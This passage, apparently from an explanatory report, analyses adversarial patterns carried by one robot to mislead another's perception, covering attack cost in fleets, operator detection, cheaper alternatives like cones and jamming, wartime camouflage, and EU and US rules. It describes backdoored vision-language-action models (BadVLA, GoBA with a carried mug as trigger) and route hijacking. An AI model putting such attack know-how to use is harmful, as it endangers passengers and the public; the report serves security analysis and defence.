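Cars in a fleet usually run the same software, so they tend to make the same mistakes. In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 robotaxis because it could let a car pass a stopped school bus. No attacker was involved, but a pattern that exploited a flaw in the shared model could likewise work on many cars.

A carrier still has to reach each victim. One lead car can mislead the car behind it, and perhaps a few others that have the display in view, but it can't affect thousands at once. The shared model mainly makes the attack cheaper to repeat. If D is the cost of finding a working pattern, c the cost of each attack and n the number of victims, then

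cost per victim = D / n + c

Suppose an attack pattern costs $100,000 to develop and $500 each time it is used. A single attack costs $100,500, but 200 attacks on cars with the same model cost an average of $1,000 each. If every car had a different model, the attacker might have to pay most of the development cost again for each car. Some of the saving from reusing a pattern depends on it working in different streets and weather, and Chahe and colleagues' patches did much worse against new backgrounds.

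An attacker who tampers with a model before the fleet receives it could make a carried object a far more reliable means of attack. The Robot Report's *The Missing Layer in Robot Safety Assurance* (2026), an article sponsored by the security company VicOne, describes two such attacks on vision-language-action models. In BadVLA, the robot works normally until a trigger appears in view, and the trigger still works after fine-tuning. GoBA's trigger is an ordinary object that a robot could easily carry, such as a coffee mug, and the attack has a success rate of 97 percent, presumably counted in runs. Both attacks require access to the model's training, which is hard to gain and which none of the patch attacks needed.

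The same article describes UniPwn, a set of Bluetooth flaws in one manufacturer's four-legged and humanoid robots. An infected robot could attack others nearby, so the infection could spread through a fleet by itself. VicOne sells tools for testing robots, which gives it a reason to stress such dangers. Unlike such an infection, an adversarial pattern doesn't copy itself, and its effect normally ends when the robot stops receiving images of it.

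### What the operator can notice and fix

A fleet operator can collect evidence from many encounters, while the owner of a single robot may have only one puzzling incident. Amazon already stores and processes sensor and camera data from its warehouse robots in its cloud. If several robots make the same odd movement near the same object, an analyst can compare their recordings.

The difficulty is picking out the attack from ordinary trouble. Waymo's remote staff helped cars in California 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, or about 1,760 times a day. Suppose these stops were spread evenly and at random over 10,000 places. Each place would then have about 0.0073 stops an hour, and the chance of three or more in a given hour would be roughly

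0.0073^3 / 6 = 0.000000065

With 10,000 places and 2,208 hours in the quarter, three stops at the same place within an hour would happen by chance only once or twice, so an alarm for them would be quite informative. Real stops cluster around roadworks and closed streets, which would cause more false alarms, but a person could dismiss many of them quickly.

A moving carrier would avoid this alarm by attacking in a different place each time, so the operator would have to search for a repeated vehicle or pattern instead of a repeated location. Route hijacking might not produce a request for help, because JackZebra's simulated victim kept driving normally. A log of missed turns would be more useful if it also recorded what was in front of the car each time.

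Warehouse arms have a similar problem because they often fail even when no one is attacking them. In a trial of Amazon's Vulcan arm in early 2025, 4,690 of 5,157 attempts to pull out an item succeeded, according to Huxiu. If failures were independent, an arm making 1,000 attempts a day would fail three times in a row at least once on about half of days. Operators could easily mistake occasional sabotage for ordinary failures. The sabotage would also do limited harm, because Amazon already passes failed picks to people.

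Once an operator recognises a pattern, it can train the model on recordings of it and send the new version to every robot. This lowers n in the cost formula. If the operator blocks the pattern after five attacks instead of 200, the attacker in the example pays $20,500 per victim. However, the attacker can compute a new pattern, and an update doesn't always fix the fault. Austin's school district reported that Waymo cars kept passing stopped school buses after earlier software changes.

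Operators can restrict a fleet more quickly than they can retrain it. Waymo halted freeway driving for more than two months in 2026 and resumed at the end of July. Its weekly rides in California in July and August were about 9 percent below June's, and Hubbard suspects that the pause contributed. Being able to change every car at once is useful, but it also means that a few convincing attacks could lead an operator to restrict its whole fleet and lose far more rides than the attacked cars provide.

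Remote staff can overrule a misled robot only if they have time. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars asked for confirmation at dark traffic lights. The requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and some cars blocked junctions while they waited. An attacker could create the same kind of queue with a pattern that only made cars ask for help, though many robots would have to carry the pattern to reach enough cars at once.

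### Cheaper ways to stop a robot

In 2023, activists in San Francisco disabled robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. The cars stayed stopped until someone removed the cones. Computing an adversarial patch is much more work than stopping a car this way.

The ratings in the table are rough judgements, since no study has compared these methods on the same fleet.

| Method | Cost and skill | Traceability | Likely effect |
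|---|---|---|---|
| Cone on the bonnet | Very low | The car films the person | One car stops |
| Blocking the road | Low | Cameras film the obstacle and often whoever left it | Every vehicle on that road stops or turns back |
| Laser aimed at a LiDAR | High | Hard to see, but needs a clear line to the sensor | False or missing obstacles |
| Radio jamming | Low to moderate | The transmitter can give away its position | A drone may hover, return or land |
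| Collision | Low skill, but costs a vehicle | Wreckage and witnesses | Damage and possible injury |
| Carried pattern | High at first, lower when repeated | The victim films the carrier | Might stop or steer the victim |

Jamming is the most serious alternative to adversarial perception attacks for someone targeting drones. Sharifi and colleagues describe demonstrations in which modest interference made commercial drones lose their control link or enter an emergency mode. The equipment is cheap, and the attacker doesn't need a copy of a neural network. Jamming works less well against a robotaxi that makes its driving decisions on board, although it could cut the car off from remote help.

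Lasers share many of the pattern's disadvantages, and hitting a moving car's LiDAR also requires tracking and aiming equipment. But a deliberate collision takes almost no preparation and works whatever software the victim runs, so someone who only wants to cause damage has little reason to use a subtler attack.

### Whether a carried pattern is worth the trouble

The main reason to doubt JackZebra's threat to fleets is that the attacker needs access to the victim's driving model. Sun and colleagues assume that an attacker can obtain the model's weights by knowing the car's make and model. That is reasonable for SimLingo, which anyone can download, but much less so for a Waymo car, because the company doesn't publish its driving models or sell its robotaxis to the public. An attacker could compute a patch on another model and hope it transfers, but that rarely worked in Wang and colleagues'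 tests on commercial cars.

The attacker also has to test the pattern near real cars, because one that works in a simulator may fail in low sun or against a car that compares its cameras with LiDAR and a map. Each test near a robotaxi gives the operator more footage of the robot carrying the pattern. An attacker who can do all this could stop the same car with a traffic cone, which costs almost nothing.

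The pattern's advantage over cones and jamming is that it can steer the victim. A cone can't take a car to a chosen street, and jamming usually triggers a fixed emergency response. JackZebra took its simulated victim to the attacker's destination on most routes, and Hanfeld and colleagues' drone led a real drone into a net. Sun and colleagues suggest that a target could be a vehicle carrying cash or a politically important passenger. If the cargo is valuable enough, an attacker might reasonably spend $100,000 on preparation.

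The real-world tests in the later version of their paper used a DonkeyCar, a small model car very different from a robotaxi, so there is still little physical evidence for steering full-size cars. That version also reports high success against TCP, which is surprising because Wong and colleagues found that TCP's GPS rules cancelled their steering patches. The difference may depend on whether those rules were active.

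An attack that uses a pattern on a screen is easier to deny than one that uses a traffic cone. Commercial vehicles already carry advertising screens, the attacker doesn't touch the victim, and the screen can return to an ordinary advertisement within a second, so a passer-by would have little reason to suspect anything.

The operator might have better evidence, because its car has probably recorded the pattern. An engineer can run the same software on the recording with the display covered up, then with an ordinary advertisement in its place. If the planned turn disappears in both cases, the pattern very likely caused it. The test would not show what the pattern's owner intended, and it only works if the operator keeps the images.

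A carried pattern makes little sense for vandals or for anyone who just wants to stop traffic. It could make sense for a well-funded attacker who wants to steer a particular camera-guided robot somewhere, can get the robot's model or a close copy, and doesn't expect anyone to be watching.

### Use outside research

Outside research, there appears to be no public report of a robot carrying a computed pattern to mislead another robot's perception, even in war. Such attacks may have happened without being reported, because armies don't publish everything they try and the owner of a misled robot may attribute the incident to a software fault.

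The nearest cases come from the war in Ukraine. Chapple reports in *Zebra Trucks* that Russian forces painted bold stripes on military trucks in 2026 to confuse Ukrainian drones that use AI to find targets. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told Chapple that the paint puts the trucks "out of distribution", meaning they no longer resemble the images used to train the drone's classifier. Humphreys expected any one paint scheme to work only briefly, presumably because the drones' makers can retrain the classifier on pictures of it.

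The stripes on the trucks are meant to fool a drone's own perception, but the trucks have human drivers and carry the pattern only to hide themselves. Nothing indicates that anyone computed the stripes to fool a particular neural network. It is uncertain whether they work, and Novak (2026) notes in *Ovako odsad izgledaju ruska vojna vozila* that many doubt it because human operators still take part in the drones' key decisions.

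Russian crews had earlier laid car tyres on the wings of parked bombers. In 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, cited this as an example of how to make an aircraft hard for computer vision to recognise. This too was a case of hiding a stationary vehicle with objects placed on it.

Russia has launched cheap decoy drones with reflectors that make them appear larger on radar, so that Ukrainian crews waste ammunition on them. These drones are robots carrying misleading objects, but their main targets are radar and the people who decide what to shoot at, and the reflectors physically alter the radar signal rather than exploit a neural network. Counting these decoys as adversarial patches would make the attack seem far more common than it is.

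Armies have a growing reason to attack machine vision. *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026) reports that some of these drones now compare the ground below with stored images, so they depend less on satellite signals that Ukraine can jam. If jamming stops working, misleading the drones' cameras becomes more attractive.

A carrier would still have to get in front of that camera. The jet-powered Geran-4 flies fast and high enough to evade the cheap interceptors Ukraine relies on (Altman 2026, *Russia's Jet-Powered Shahed Drones Are Quickly Evolving*). A drone slowed by a large printed sheet would have even less chance of keeping up, so slow drones that hover or follow people are more plausible victims.

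### What the rules require

None of the main EU and US rules for vehicles, machines and drones specifically requires testing against a physical pattern carried by another machine, though several could cover the risk in general terms.

| Rule | What it covers | Date | Closest requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Road vehicles in countries that apply it | In the EU, new types from July 2022 and all new vehicles from July 2024 | Manufacturers must assess, reduce and monitor cyber risks |
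| ISO/SAE 21434 | Electronics in road vehicles | Published in August 2021, voluntary | Engineers rate the harm and feasibility of each threat |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk AI systems | August 2026 or August 2027 in the 2024 text | Measures against adversarial examples where appropriate |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Machines, including warehouse robots | 20 January 2027 | Control systems must withstand foreseeable malicious attempts |
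| US vehicle guidance | Cars and their equipment | 2022, voluntary | Manufacturers should consider manipulated sensors |
| US Remote ID rule | Most drones | Operators from September 2023 | Drones must broadcast their identity and position |

Regulation 155 matters more to robotaxi companies as they expand. The US doesn't apply it, but Japan and EU members do, and Herger lists Japan, Germany, France, Spain and the Netherlands among Waymo's planned markets. The regulation requires manufacturers to test their security measures and to report on attacks to the approval authority at least once a year. Its list of threats includes false satellite-navigation signals and false messages from other vehicles. It doesn't name carried patterns, but a manufacturer could add them to its own risk assessment.

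Engineers can use a method in ISO/SAE 21434 to rate how feasible an attack is, based on the time, expertise, product knowledge, opportunity and equipment it requires. An adversarial pattern carried by a robot scores as difficult on time, expertise and product knowledge, although a public road offers plenty of opportunity. A company could follow the standard carefully, rate the attack as unlikely and decide not to test it. That might be a fair decision for a robotaxi whose model is secret, but it would be harder to defend for a robot built on a model that anyone can download.

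Article 15 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to covering these attacks because it mentions inputs designed to make a model err. But it doesn't prescribe a particular test, and it doesn't apply directly to most cars and drones, which the EU regulates under separate vehicle and aviation laws. It can apply to a warehouse robot if AI performs a safety function and the machine needs an outside assessment.

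Under the 2024 text, Article 15 applies from August 2026 to a list of high-risk uses and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as machinery. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving these deadlines to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, so a manufacturer has to check the amended text before relying on either pair of dates.

The Machinery Regulation could have more effect on warehouse robots. Where the risks justify it, the regulation requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable attempts by outsiders to create a hazard. Published experiments make an attack with a printed patch easier to foresee each year, but a manufacturer could still argue that nobody is likely to bring a patch into a locked warehouse. Harmonised technical standards may eventually settle which attacks count as reasonably foreseeable.

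In the US, no federal safety standard requires a cybersecurity test for cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's voluntary 2022 guidance advises manufacturers to consider altered road signs, blinded cameras and inputs that cause false detections, and a carried patch fits that description well. A separate order requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving, but a car that followed an attacker to the wrong street without hitting anything would not appear in those reports.

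US drone rules deal mostly with identity, airspace and safe operation. In August 2025, the Federal Aviation Administration proposed rules for flights beyond the operator's line of sight, including cybersecurity measures to prevent unauthorized access to an operator's systems. But a drone carrying a printed adversarial pattern can attack another drone's perception without access to those systems.
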